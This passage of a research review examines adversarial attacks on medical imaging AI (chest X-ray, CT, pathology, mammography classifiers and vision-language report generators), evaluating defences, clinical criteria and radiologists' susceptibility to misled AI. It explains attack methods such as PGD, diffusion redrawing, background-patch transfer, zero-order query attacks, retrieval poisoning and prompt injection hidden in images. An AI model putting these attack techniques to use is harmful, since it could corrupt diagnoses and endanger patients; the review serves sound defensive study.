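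A model with two sets of layers did not differ significantly from an ordinary model in AUC, sensitivity or specificity on clean images. However, the test set had 202 X-rays, and Han and colleagues counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001, so a moderate loss of accuracy could easily go undetected.

In a larger test on 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the model with two sets of layers nearly matched the ordinary model but did slightly worse on enlarged hearts, partial lung collapse and fluid in the lungs. It also did better than an adversarially trained model with a single set of layers.

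Han and colleagues also repeated the training with 1% and 10% of the images. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax, the single-set model did about as well with 10% of the data as with all of it, while the two-set model kept improving with more data. Both models still had trouble with pneumonia, perhaps because only 2.4% of CheXpert images are positive for it. The single-set model also had trouble with enlarged hearts, which suggests that adversarial training impairs the detection of more than just faint signs.

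Han and colleagues measured accuracy on real images with the clean set of layers, but they associate robustness with the other set. This is a practical difficulty because a hospital does not know whether an incoming X-ray has been altered, so it has to use one set for every image or rely on a detector to choose. Judging robustness in practice would require the accuracy under an attack computed on the clean set, which a hospital would normally run.

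### Radiologists rate the explanation maps

Han and colleagues also asked whether adversarial training makes a model's reasoning easier to follow. Six radiologists rated the models' saliency maps, which show the loss gradient, for 100 images of each type. The ratings ran from 0 (no connection with the disease) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous connection).

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, one set of layers | Adversarial training, two sets |
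|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, but the best average is still below 3, the score for a "definite partial correlation". Adding random noise to the training images helped much less. In a smaller comparison with one radiologist, maps from two models trained on noisy X-rays averaged 1.14 and 1.35, compared with 2.14 for maps from an adversarially trained model.

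The mathematics of the attack explains part of this. For small ε, the extra loss that an L∞ attacker can cause is approximately

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where g₁ to gₙ are the gradients for the individual pixels. Adversarial training keeps this sum small, so the model is pushed to respond to few pixels and the map loses much of its speckle. Whether clearer maps lead to better diagnoses is a separate question, which Han and colleagues leave to future work.

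### Transformers and tissue slides

Instead of retraining a fragile network, developers can choose a less fragile design. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. Both models had to tell three types of kidney cancer apart on microscope slides. The table gives their AUC under PGD.

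| Model | Clean | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer, ordinary training | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

Without adversarial training, the transformer was clearly more robust, and Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend transformers for large-scale use in pathology on this basis. But after adversarial training, the ResNet had the higher AUC at every budget, and its clean AUC had dropped by only 0.006.

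The choice is less clear on other measures. At the largest of these budgets, PGD succeeded on 6.7% of individual slide pieces for the adversarially trained ResNet and 3.8% for the transformer. On a harder task, telling two types of stomach cancer apart, that ResNet's score fell from 0.754 to 0.595 and the transformer's from 0.737 to 0.657.

If pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest of these budgets is only about 0.4 of a grey level, which rounding could erase when the image is saved as an ordinary 8-bit file. At ε = 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, PGD succeeded on 64.0% of the pieces for the undefended ResNet and 60.9% for the undefended transformer, so the transformer's advantage had nearly vanished. The experiment included no budgets between 0.4 and 25.5 grey levels, the range where most of the chest X-ray attacks lie.

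Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried Han's two sets of normalisation layers. These protected the model well, but no better than ordinary adversarial training, and the clean AUC was slightly lower, at 0.946.

### Fresh examples on CT

In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether the adversarial examples have to be made during training. They used a network that estimates how confident a human viewer would be that a faint disc, 3 to 7 mm wide, is present in a CT image of a plastic test object. These estimates help hospitals find the lowest usable radiation dose.

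The team first made adversarial examples in advance, retrained the network on them, attacked the new network and repeated the process. This did not make the network more robust. They then generated new examples at every training step and gave clean and attacked images equal weight. The success rate of the Carlini and Wagner attack on the confidence score fell from 52% to 7%, with no significant loss of performance on clean images.

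Balli and colleagues call generating adversarial examples during training the most effective approach, but the only alternative they report is retraining on ready-made examples. The 7% may also overstate how well the defence works. The Carlini and Wagner attack has no fixed limit on perturbation size and usually succeeds on nearly every image when a network has no defence, yet here it failed on almost half. The team had to convert the network's single confidence value into four classes for the attack, which may have made it harder to find a perturbation.

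After adversarial training, FGSM attacks almost never succeeded with changes below 1% of the brightness range, but they succeeded about 60% of the time at 10%. The plain background of a test object makes the task simpler than finding a nodule among ribs and blood vessels, so adversarial training could reduce accuracy more on patients' scans.

### Cleaning the image first

Purification defences try to remove the perturbation from an image before the model receives it, without changing the model itself. Rao and colleagues tested one called pixel deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the result. It needs no training, but it lowered the AUC on clean X-rays from 0.878 to 0.703. On images attacked at 4 grey levels, the AUC was 0.688.

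They also combined pixel deflection with adversarial training. In their graph, the combination does better than adversarial training alone once ε exceeds 0.03, or about 7.7 grey levels, and its AUC stays steady as ε grows.

The comparison is unfair to adversarial training. Rao and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained model using its own gradients, but they tested pixel deflection, alone and combined with adversarial training, on examples computed for an undefended DenseNet-121. Those examples were not adapted to the new weights or the deflected pixels. The adversarially trained model also resisted transferred examples better than those computed from its own gradients, so the combination's advantage may come from the easier test.

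To adapt an attack to pixel deflection, the attacker would deflect the image in many random ways, average the gradients and look for a perturbation that works on most of the deflected images. If the smoothing step gave no useful gradient, the attacker could replace it in the calculation with a similar operation that does. Dong and colleagues call for standard testing to include attacks tailored to each defence. For adversarial training, computing PGD on the defended model's weights already provides much of that tailoring.

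Dong and colleagues describe a more elaborate purifier, MedRDF, which works with an existing model. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, removes the noise with a trained denoiser, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. It also gives doctors a score for how robust the final prediction is.

Voting over noisy copies is also the basis of randomised smoothing, a certified defence. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, however clever the attack. For a yes-or-no question, if the winning answer has a probability of at least p when the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the answer cannot change as long as the perturbation's L2 norm stays below

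R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.99 into 2.33. With σ = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by one grey level gives an L2 norm of 0.88, so this proof would cover a change of about two-thirds of a grey level to every pixel.

The noise needed for that guarantee has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels. A 1 cm nodule covers about 25 pixels at this image size. Averaging over them reduces the noise to about 13 levels, which still exceeds the nodule's estimated contrast of 4 to 8. A denoiser can use the surrounding anatomy to recover some of the image, but it may also remove the nodule. Dong and colleagues see this as a particular risk of purifying medical images, because the part that matters for the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels.

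## What radiologists see in adversarial images

Like a denoiser, an attack can erase a nodule, and a model that then reports no nodule is right about the picture. An attack exposes a fault in the model only if the model's answer changes while a clinician's reading stays the same. With f for the model, h for the clinician, x for the original image and x′ for the altered one, the criterion is

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and h(x′) = h(x)

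Whether a radiologist can see a perturbation is a different question from whether it affects how they read the X-ray. They may notice grain all over an image and still read it correctly, or fail to notice that a nodule has gone. Most claims in this literature are about visibility. Gabriel and Yusuf, for example, call their perturbations imperceptible after comparing clean and attacked images themselves. The viewing test by Bortsova and colleagues also measured only how noticeable the changes were.

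A proper test also needs a control, because clinicians don't always agree with their own earlier readings. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Foote, Asif and colleagues, 2021) included one in a small test on microscope images of breast tissue. The researchers picked 20 images with tumour cells that their network classified correctly before a PGD attack and wrongly after it. A pathologist who did not know the labels read the originals and the attacked versions, then read a second copy of each. The pathologist found tumour in 17 of the 20 originals on the first reading and 18 on the second, and in 18 of the attacked images both times.

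The attack therefore affected the pathologist no more than rereading the same images did. But with one reader and 20 images, the test could easily miss a drop of ten percentage points. It also included no healthy tissue, so it can't show whether an attack might make a pathologist see tumour where there is none.

The criterion is weak when a radiologist overlooks a faint nodule in the original image, because an attacker can then erase the nodule without changing the reading. A careful study would use patients with disease confirmed by CT or biopsy, and count only the images in which the radiologist found the disease before the attack.

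### Why similarity scores cannot settle it

Researchers often report SSIM instead of asking a clinician. SSIM averages local scores over the whole image, so a small change in one place hardly affects it. Take a nodule 1 cm wide on a 40 cm X-ray that has been shrunk to 224 pixels. It is about 6 pixels across. SSIM commonly calculates a score in a window 11 pixels wide around each pixel, and only about 16 × 16 = 256 of the 50,176 windows touch the nodule. If an attacker erased it and the score fell to zero in all of those windows, the average would still be

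1 − 256 / 50,176 ≈ 0.995

Bortsova's FGSM images at 2.55 grey levels scored 0.95 on average on chest X-rays. An image that no longer shows the evidence for its diagnosis scores higher, even though noise as faint as Bortsova's is unlikely to hide most nodules.

*CSIM* (2024), which proposes an alternative measure, lists SSIM's insensitivity to small local changes on a broad, even background as a well-known limitation. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025) raises the same concern about retinal photographs, where a local change may be the crucial medical detail. According to *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024), SSIM and PSNR scores usually do not match human readers' judgments. The gold standard for low-dose CT denoising is to measure how accurately several radiologists perform a defined task, such as finding lesions, but such studies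 are slow and expensive.

Two newer scores have similar problems. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, and a lower value means the images are more alike. Those features aren't necessarily relevant to a diagnosis. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images, so it can't show whether the signs of disease in one patient's X-ray were preserved. FID is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A perfect match would score 0, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, found an average FID of 43 between random halves of a set of 320 real X-rays.

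### Redrawing the X-ray with a diffusion model

In August 2026, Basudha Pal and colleagues set out the clinical criterion in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* and tested their own attack against it. In their attack, a diffusion model redraws the whole X-ray instead of adding a perturbation to its pixels, and the attacker adjusts the text input that guides the model until the classifier gives a wrong answer. (The COVID-19 study behind Yang's perturbation budget is by a different Pal.)

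A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images with the help of a text description. In this attack, an encoder first compresses the X-ray into a smaller array of numbers, z₀. The program then mixes in random noise η:

zₜ = √α · z₀ + √(1 − α) · η

The value of α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original remains. The diffusion network estimates the noise from zₜ and from e, a numerical form of the prompt "chest X-ray image of t pathology", in which t is a placeholder with no fixed meaning. The program subtracts the estimate η̂ and rescales:

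ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − α) · η̂(zₜ, e)) / √α

A decoder turns ẑ₀, the estimate of z₀, back into an image. Changing e changes the estimate and so slightly changes the X-ray. The program calculates how the classifier's loss depends on e and adjusts the text encoder accordingly, while the diffusion network and the classifier stay frozen.

Pal and colleagues attacked models for one disease, atelectasis, and models with 15 outputs. In the single-disease task, the attack targets the opposite of the true label and keeps whichever successful image is closest to the original. In the multi-disease task, an attack succeeds only if the model classifies as absent every finding that is truly present, and its outputs for the other findings may change freely. The table shows the AUC.

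| Task and network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.793 | 0.499 | 0.453 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.689 | 0.565 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.403 |
| Multi-disease, DenseNet | 0.832 | 0.523 | 0.564 | 0.537 | 0.488 |
| Multi-disease, ResNet | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.503 | 0.538 | 0.453 |
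| Multi-disease, EfficientNet | 0.799 | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |

The diffusion images also had the highest SSIM, at 0.91, compared with 0.85 for Carlini and Wagner, 0.81 for PGD and 0.52 for FGSM. Pal and colleagues conclude that their attack does the most damage and changes the image least.

The comparison attacks, FGSM and PGD, look too weak to support the claim about damage. Pal and colleagues don't report ε for either. FGSM's SSIM of 0.52 suggests a large ε, since Bortsova's images still scored 0.67 at 7.7 grey levels. Yet PGD lowered the ResNet's AUC for atelectasis by only 0.011, whereas a change of one grey level cut the AUC of Dong's undefended ResNet-18 from 0.710 to 0.233. FGSM also did more damage than PGD in three of the six rows, which is a common sign that PGD was badly tuned.

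The study also lacks an important control. It did not redraw the same images with an ordinary, unadjusted prompt, which would have shown how much of the fall in AUC came from the attack. Redrawing an X-ray loses detail even without an attack, because Stable Diffusion, the generator in this study, typically compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels into four numbers. A classifier that relies on fine detail would do worse on any redrawn image. Lost detail alone should push the AUC towards 0.5, and four of the six diffusion results lie between 0.44 and 0.57. Only the atelectasis results for DenseNet and EfficientNet, at about 0.39 and 0.40, are clearly worse than guessing, so there the attack must have reversed part of the ranking. Even in the DenseNet's case, if a plain redraw had already lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.60, the attack would account for only about half of the total fall.

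Pal and colleagues also tried defences on the multi-disease EfficientNet. Blurring the images raised the AUC under the diffusion attack from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Adding diffusion images to the training set helped more, raising the AUC to 0.536 when they made up 75% of the adversarial training mix, but that is still far below the 0.799 on clean images. It is unclear from the paper whether the team recomputed the attack for the retrained model. If they reused the old images, 0.536 could overstate the model's robustness.

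### What one clinician made of the redrawn images

A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the single-disease images and 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. The results section discusses the first figure, but the second appears only in the abstract. The paper lists its reliance on a single clinician as a limitation. It does not report the number of images or indicate whether the clinician knew which ones the team had altered.

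A figure of 73.8% requires at least 42 images, with 31 readings unchanged, and 95.9% requires at least 49. If the sample was 42, the 95% confidence interval for the 73.8% figure would run from about 59% to 85%.

Taken at face value, the multi-disease result means that about a quarter of the redrawn X-rays also changed the human reading, so those images fail the criterion. The diffusion model may have added or removed signs of disease, and a classifier whose output changed may have been correct. If so, the AUCs of 0.44 to 0.49 partly measure how well the models detected real changes in the images.

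The changed readings may instead reflect clinicians' own inconsistency. A full reading covers many findings, and a change in any of them could count as a change. If a clinician repeated an answer 98% of the time on each of 15 findings, independently of the others, only 74% of complete readings would match (0.98¹⁵), even with identical images. A second reading of the unaltered originals, like the one in Foote's study, would distinguish this inconsistency from changes in the disease.

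It also matters whether the clinician's unchanged readings and the model's changed answers fall on the same images. If an attack changes the model's answer on a share s of images and leaves the clinician's reading unchanged on a share c, it does both on at least s + c − 1. An attack that changed the model's answer on 80% of images and left 73.8% of readings unchanged could meet the criterion on as few as 54%. Pal and colleagues write that they kept the images on which the attack succeeded for evaluation, so the clinician may have read only those. The atelectasis AUCs, however, must include failed attacks, because they would otherwise be 0.

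The experiment still goes further than most because it relies on a clinician's judgment of the diagnosis instead of a similarity score. The 95.9% figure is reasonable evidence that one clinician could usually still recognize atelectasis in the redrawn images.

### Smooth shadows and edited reports

Other researchers have tried to make attacks resemble the ways in which real X-rays vary. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, used uneven brightness, which can arise when radiation reaches different parts of the picture unequally. Their attack multiplies the image X by a smooth field B, and taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

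log X′ = log X + log B

The attack models log B as a polynomial in the pixel's position, so that brightness changes gradually across the chest, and can also warp the grid of positions slightly. It raises the classifier's loss, with penalties on large coefficients and strong warping.

The attack's white-box success rate was 34% to 39% on three networks that distinguish pneumonia from normal X-rays, compared with 100% for most of the noise attacks. The attacker has far less freedom with the main version of this attack, which has 567 adjustable numbers (55 polynomial coefficients and a 16 by 16 grid of control points), than with an ordinary attack on a 224 by 224 image, which can set 50,176 pixels separately.

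The smooth fields transferred better, fooling the other networks on 6% to 20% of images, while no noise attack exceeded 2.5%. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the fields' realism. Another likely reason is that they ran the noise attacks with Foolbox's default settings, which may have limited transfer, as those settings did in the 2018 study by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues.

No clinician rated these images. Tian and colleagues instead used BRISQUE, an automatic quality score for which lower is better. Their images scored 28.6 to 29.5, and most of the noise attacks scored about 30. They describe the noise as obvious, so BRISQUE doesn't seem to measure the difference that matters to them. A radiologist can probably still read an X-ray with a gentle brightness gradient across the chest. But pneumonia often appears as a hazy bright area, and a field that darkened the base of one lung might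 hide a faint one.

CoRPA, an attack by Rafferty and colleagues, generates X-rays from edited reports. It uses 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule" or "pleural fluid", which a consultant radiologist helped define for six labels. Some edits stay within one disease, for example by replacing one sign of pleural effusion with another. The rest add a sign of a second disease. The team made 14,360 images from 3,590 test cases.

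The average success rate was 47.3% for edits within a disease and 88.2% when the program added a second disease. The higher figure is weak evidence about robustness, because a model counted as correct on those images only if it ranked the original label and the new one as its top two out of six. A model that ranked the labels at random would fail this test 14 times in 15, giving an attack success rate of 93%. More than half of these images came from healthy patients, so the correct answer required both "healthy" and a disease in the top two.

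Edits within a disease come closer to the clinical criterion because they are meant to leave the diagnosis unchanged. But the image generator may have changed it, and the radiologist who chose the concepts did not check the images. The team also did not generate X-rays from unedited reports, which would have shown how often the models fail on synthetic images in general.

### Can radiologists spot a manipulated image?

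Even if an attack changes the visible disease, a radiologist might notice that something is wrong with the image. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested this with mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained two generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. One GAN added cancer to healthy mammograms, and the other removed it from mammograms that showed it.

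After the images were altered, the AI reversed 251 of the 363 diagnoses it had originally got right (69.1%). It did so on 42 of the 44 images from which cancer was removed and 209 of the 319 in which it was inserted. By the clinical criterion, most of these reversals are probably not errors of perception, because the AI mostly recognised what the GANs had drawn. When Zhou and colleagues scored the altered images by what they were meant to show, the AI's AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real mammograms. The same objection applies to attacks that insert or remove nodules in CT scans.

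Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real, without making a diagnosis. They began with 100 mammograms they knew were real and 100 others that were also real, though they weren't told this. Next, they judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then trained on 100 sets, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two. Finally, they judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

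| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before training | After | Real images recognised, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

The readers' average accuracy was 64% both before and after training, although Zhou and colleagues write that the training showed promise. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years spotted more altered images mainly by calling more images fake, including half of the real ones.

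Altered images would be rare in a hospital, so even the best reader would wrongly flag far more unaltered images than the altered ones they caught. Among 10,000 mammograms with 10 altered ones, a radiologist who spots 71% of the altered images and wrongly suspects 6% of the unaltered ones would catch 7 and raise about 600 false alarms.

An earlier study, *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018), did ask for diagnoses. It showed three radiologists a mixture of original and altered mammograms and scored their answers against the original diagnosis. The alterations misled the humans too, lowering their AUCs from 0.77–0.84 to 0.59–0.69 on images of 512 by 408 pixels. The same readers could tell which of these images had been altered, with AUCs of 0.92–0.97, because the GAN left grid-like marks. On smaller images, where the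 marks were harder to see, two of the three detected alterations no better than by guessing.

Newer generators leave fewer traces. Wang and colleagues asked general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Google to add a disease to normal chest X-rays. Four radiologists viewing one image at a time identified 34.0% of the results as synthetic and wrongly suspected 7.6% of real X-rays. They then saw each fake they had missed beside a real X-ray with the same disease, and picked out the fake in 79% to 84% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Manipulation is therefore much easier to notice side by side than in ordinary work. Experience may not help much. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study of X-rays made with ChatGPT in which radiologists' accuracy did not correlate with their years of practice.

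### Reading with a fooled AI

When an adversarial perturbation is small, the radiologist sees an X-ray that looks unaltered and a wrong answer from the AI. No published study appears to have had radiologists read attacked chest X-rays together with the attacked model's output. Several experiments have recreated this situation by changing the AI's answer instead of the image.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether incorrect AI results affect radiologists' decisions on 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer. Radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan, first alone and then in three sessions with answers presented as coming from a real AI. The team had chosen these answers in advance, and 12 were wrong. Six radiologists took part, and the analysis left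 out one who had realized the AI wasn't real.

On the four cancers that the sham AI called normal, radiologists missed 2.7% without AI and 33.0% with AI when they believed its result would stay in the patient's file. The miss rate was 26.7% when they believed the result would not be kept, and 20.7% when it would be kept but the AI also drew a box around anything it found suspicious. On the eight healthy patients that the AI called abnormal, unnecessary follow-up rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% with it.

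If these rates held for an attack that hid 100 cancers from the AI, radiologists using it would miss 21 to 33 of them, compared with about 3 if they worked without it. They would still catch most of the cancers, but using the AI would make them a much weaker safeguard. The estimate is rough because five readers and four cancers give only 20 decisions per session.

Real AI errors can have a larger effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues in which ten readers used a commercial product. On cancers that the product missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, and eye tracking showed that they looked at these images slightly less closely. On healthy cases that the AI had flagged, however, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Bernstein found the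 opposite for false alarms, so it is unclear whether radiologists would catch an attack that makes a model flag a healthy image.

In another mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists simulated AI suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. An attacker who altered few images would benefit from the same trust, since the AI would have been reliable on the rest.

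The damage is sometimes smaller. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study in radiography, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, compared with participants' answers before they saw any feedback. Committing to an answer first may offer some protection, but it made little difference in a study by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. Six radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own reading, and changed a correct reading to match it in 33.9% when they saw it afterwards.

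In Pesapane's study, adding heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. An experiment described in a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, had less encouraging results. When the AI was wrong, physicians were right 23.6% of the time with explanations specific to the image and 26.1% with general explanations of how the AI worked.

Heatmaps might help even less during an attack. Pesapane and colleagues altered the AI's recommendation, so the heatmap presumably still came from the original analysis and could contradict the false rating. An adversarial perturbation changes the analysis itself. When Foote and colleagues made their network overlook tumours, its saliency maps shifted away from the tumour cells, so a radiologist checking such a map would find nothing to contradict the wrong answer.

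## Attacks on models that combine images and text

The classifiers in the earlier sections can report only findings from a fixed list. Newer chest X-ray systems link images to language. Some score how well an X-ray matches a written description, while others write a report or answer questions about the image. According to *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images*, a 2026 review, chest radiography is the most mature field for these vision-language models because large datasets pair X-rays with reports.

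Attack research has not kept up with models that combine images and text. Many experiments use general-purpose models or mix X-rays with other medical images, and some don't report scores from before the attack.

### Where a perturbation enters

A matching model has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives an X-ray and its own report similar embeddings. To check for a pneumothorax, a user can write the descriptions "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" and compare them:

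p = eˢᵃ / (eˢᵃ + eˢᵇ)

Here a and b are the cosine similarities between the image's embedding and those of the two descriptions (1 means they point in the same direction), and s is a scaling constant, often about 100. If a is 0.30 and b is 0.27, the probability of a pneumothorax is 0.95. A perturbation that changes a to 0.28 and b to 0.29 lowers the probability to 0.27.

The user can add a finding by typing its name, without collecting labelled images. Once the text descriptions of the findings are fixed, only the image's embedding can change, so the model works like an ordinary classifier whose last layer is computed from text. FGSM and PGD therefore apply without modification.

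In a report generator, an image encoder feeds a language model, as *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation* describes. The language model writes the report y₁, y₂, … yₙ one word or word fragment at a time:

P(report) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)

Each word the model generates depends on the X-ray x and on the words before it. If a perturbation makes the model begin with "There is no" instead of "There is a", the rest of the report may follow from that mistake. Question-answering models work the same way, with the question as an extra input.

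Some systems also look up similar past cases before they write. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks these systems, which could retrieve misleading cases when given an altered image. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* covers a different weakness, models following instructions hidden in an image.

### When is a written report wrong?

Word overlap can score a reversed diagnosis as a smaller change to a report than a harmless rewording. Suppose a model's report on a clean X-ray reads "There is a small left pneumothorax", and after an attack it reads "There is no left pneumothorax". The two sentences share four words, which gives an F1 score for word overlap of 0.73. Rewording the original as "Small pneumothorax on the left" keeps the diagnosis but scores only 0.55.

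Other measures extract the medical content first. CheXbert is a program that labels 14 findings in a report, and its F1 score compares those labels with the ones from a reference report. RadGraph extracts medical terms and the relations between them. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) defines its score as

RadGraph F1 = ½ (F1 for terms + F1 for relations)

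CheXbert and RadGraph scores can disagree. *LaB-RAG* (2024) gives an example where two generated reports had the same CheXbert labels as the radiologist's report, so both scored 1.0. Their RadGraph scores were 0.63 and 0.48, and both reports contained substantive errors. An attack could add errors like these without lowering the CheXbert score. According to *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025), even empty reports score above zero on CheXbert, mainly because it labels them "no finding".

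As with classifiers, the measured success of an attack depends on the reference used. Comparing the model's report after the attack with a radiologist's report includes mistakes the model made before the attack, while comparing it with the model's report on the unaltered image can count corrected mistakes as successes. A radiologist could judge whether the change in the report would affect the patient's care, but *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* notes that most earlier studies of report generators used text similarity or extracted labels.

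### False reports from altered backgrounds

In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six vision-language models without using their weights. Their program locates the medically important part of the image and perturbs only ten square patches outside it. It adjusts the patches until four public CLIP encoders give the image an embedding close to that of a target picture, which starts as a false diagnosis written on a white background.

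If the program locates the important region correctly, the attack leaves the signs of disease unchanged, so a changed diagnosis would be a real error. It is harder to show that a changed diagnosis is an error for the diffusion-generated images in the previous section.

The perturbation limit was 16/255, or 16 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. GPT-4 compared each model's text before and after the attack and scored how far the diagnosis had shifted. On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the scores ranged from 0.38 for MedVLM-R1 to 0.80 for BioMedLlama-Vision, both medical models. The commercial models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received scores of 0.46 and 0.43.

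The judge compared two generated texts, so these scores do not measure the share of diagnoses that became wrong, and the experiment has no accuracy figure from before the attack. It also lacks a control with a harmless perturbation of the same size, which would show how much the score reflects ordinary rewording.

That control matters because, for some models, the score depended only weakly on the perturbation budget. Across several types of medical image, the score for Gemini was 0.33 at 4 grey levels, 0.34 at 8 and 0.48 at 16. Either the attack already worked fairly well at 4 levels, or the judge gave about 0.3 to almost any change in the text.

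The results also depended on the judge's instructions, which were to give low scores to text that described the wrong type of scan or added irrelevant material. An older attack, FOA-Attack, scored 0.62 to 0.67 on chest X-rays with three open models but 0.08 with GPT-5. GPT-5 may have resisted the attack, or it may have written text so unlike a chest X-ray report that the judge counted the attack as a failure.

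Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, rated 30 cases for each type of image. They rated the clinical harm of the attacked text at 3.94 out of 5 on average. Image quality averaged 3.5, where 3 meant noticeable but still interpretable and 5 meant indistinguishable from the original. The quality ratings suggest that the interns could often see the perturbations, which Ghosh and colleagues call imperceptible. The perturbation budget was also about six times the change that Bortsova and colleagues could see on X-rays, although it applied only to the background patches.

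There appears to be no published experiment in which radiologists rated the reports of a dedicated chest X-ray report generator, such as CheXagent, before and after an attack. The closest work, *No Evidence of Disease* (Irshad, Kim and Kim, 2026), studies attacks that make report generators produce clinically dangerous errors about chest CT scans.

### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of judging free text. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) used PGD to attack models answering questions from OmniMedVQA, a collection of medical images and questions. The table shows accuracy on the X-ray questions, which the study does not break down by body part. MedGemma is a medical model from Google, and the Qwen models are general-purpose models from Alibaba.

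| Model | Before | After PGD | Correct answers kept, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73% | 59% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 89% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned on OmniMedVQA | 92.2% | 23.5% | 26% |

MedGemma's medical training gave it no clear advantage. Across all eight image types, it kept at most 79% of its correct answers, compared with 76% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 86% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

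Fine-tuning slightly raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on clean X-rays but made the attack far more damaging. The model may have come to rely on fine detail that PGD can easily disturb. Or the attack may have worked better because the fine-tuned model had learned to answer in exactly the format that the loss measured. In that case, the other models' scores would overstate their robustness.

These results can't be placed on the grey-level scale because the only ε that Pramana and colleagues give, 0.01 for adversarial training, limits changes to the model's input embeddings rather than to pixels. That training worked well against PGD, raising the fine-tuned model's accuracy under attack from 26.1% to 82.3% across all image types, while its clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The researchers did not test stronger attacks designed around the defence.

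An attacker can also do without the weights if the system reveals how likely it considers each possible next word. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* uses these scores to search for a perturbation. Methods of this kind typically estimate the gradient by trying a random pattern u in both directions:

g ≈ u × [L(x + σu) − L(x − σu)] / 2σ

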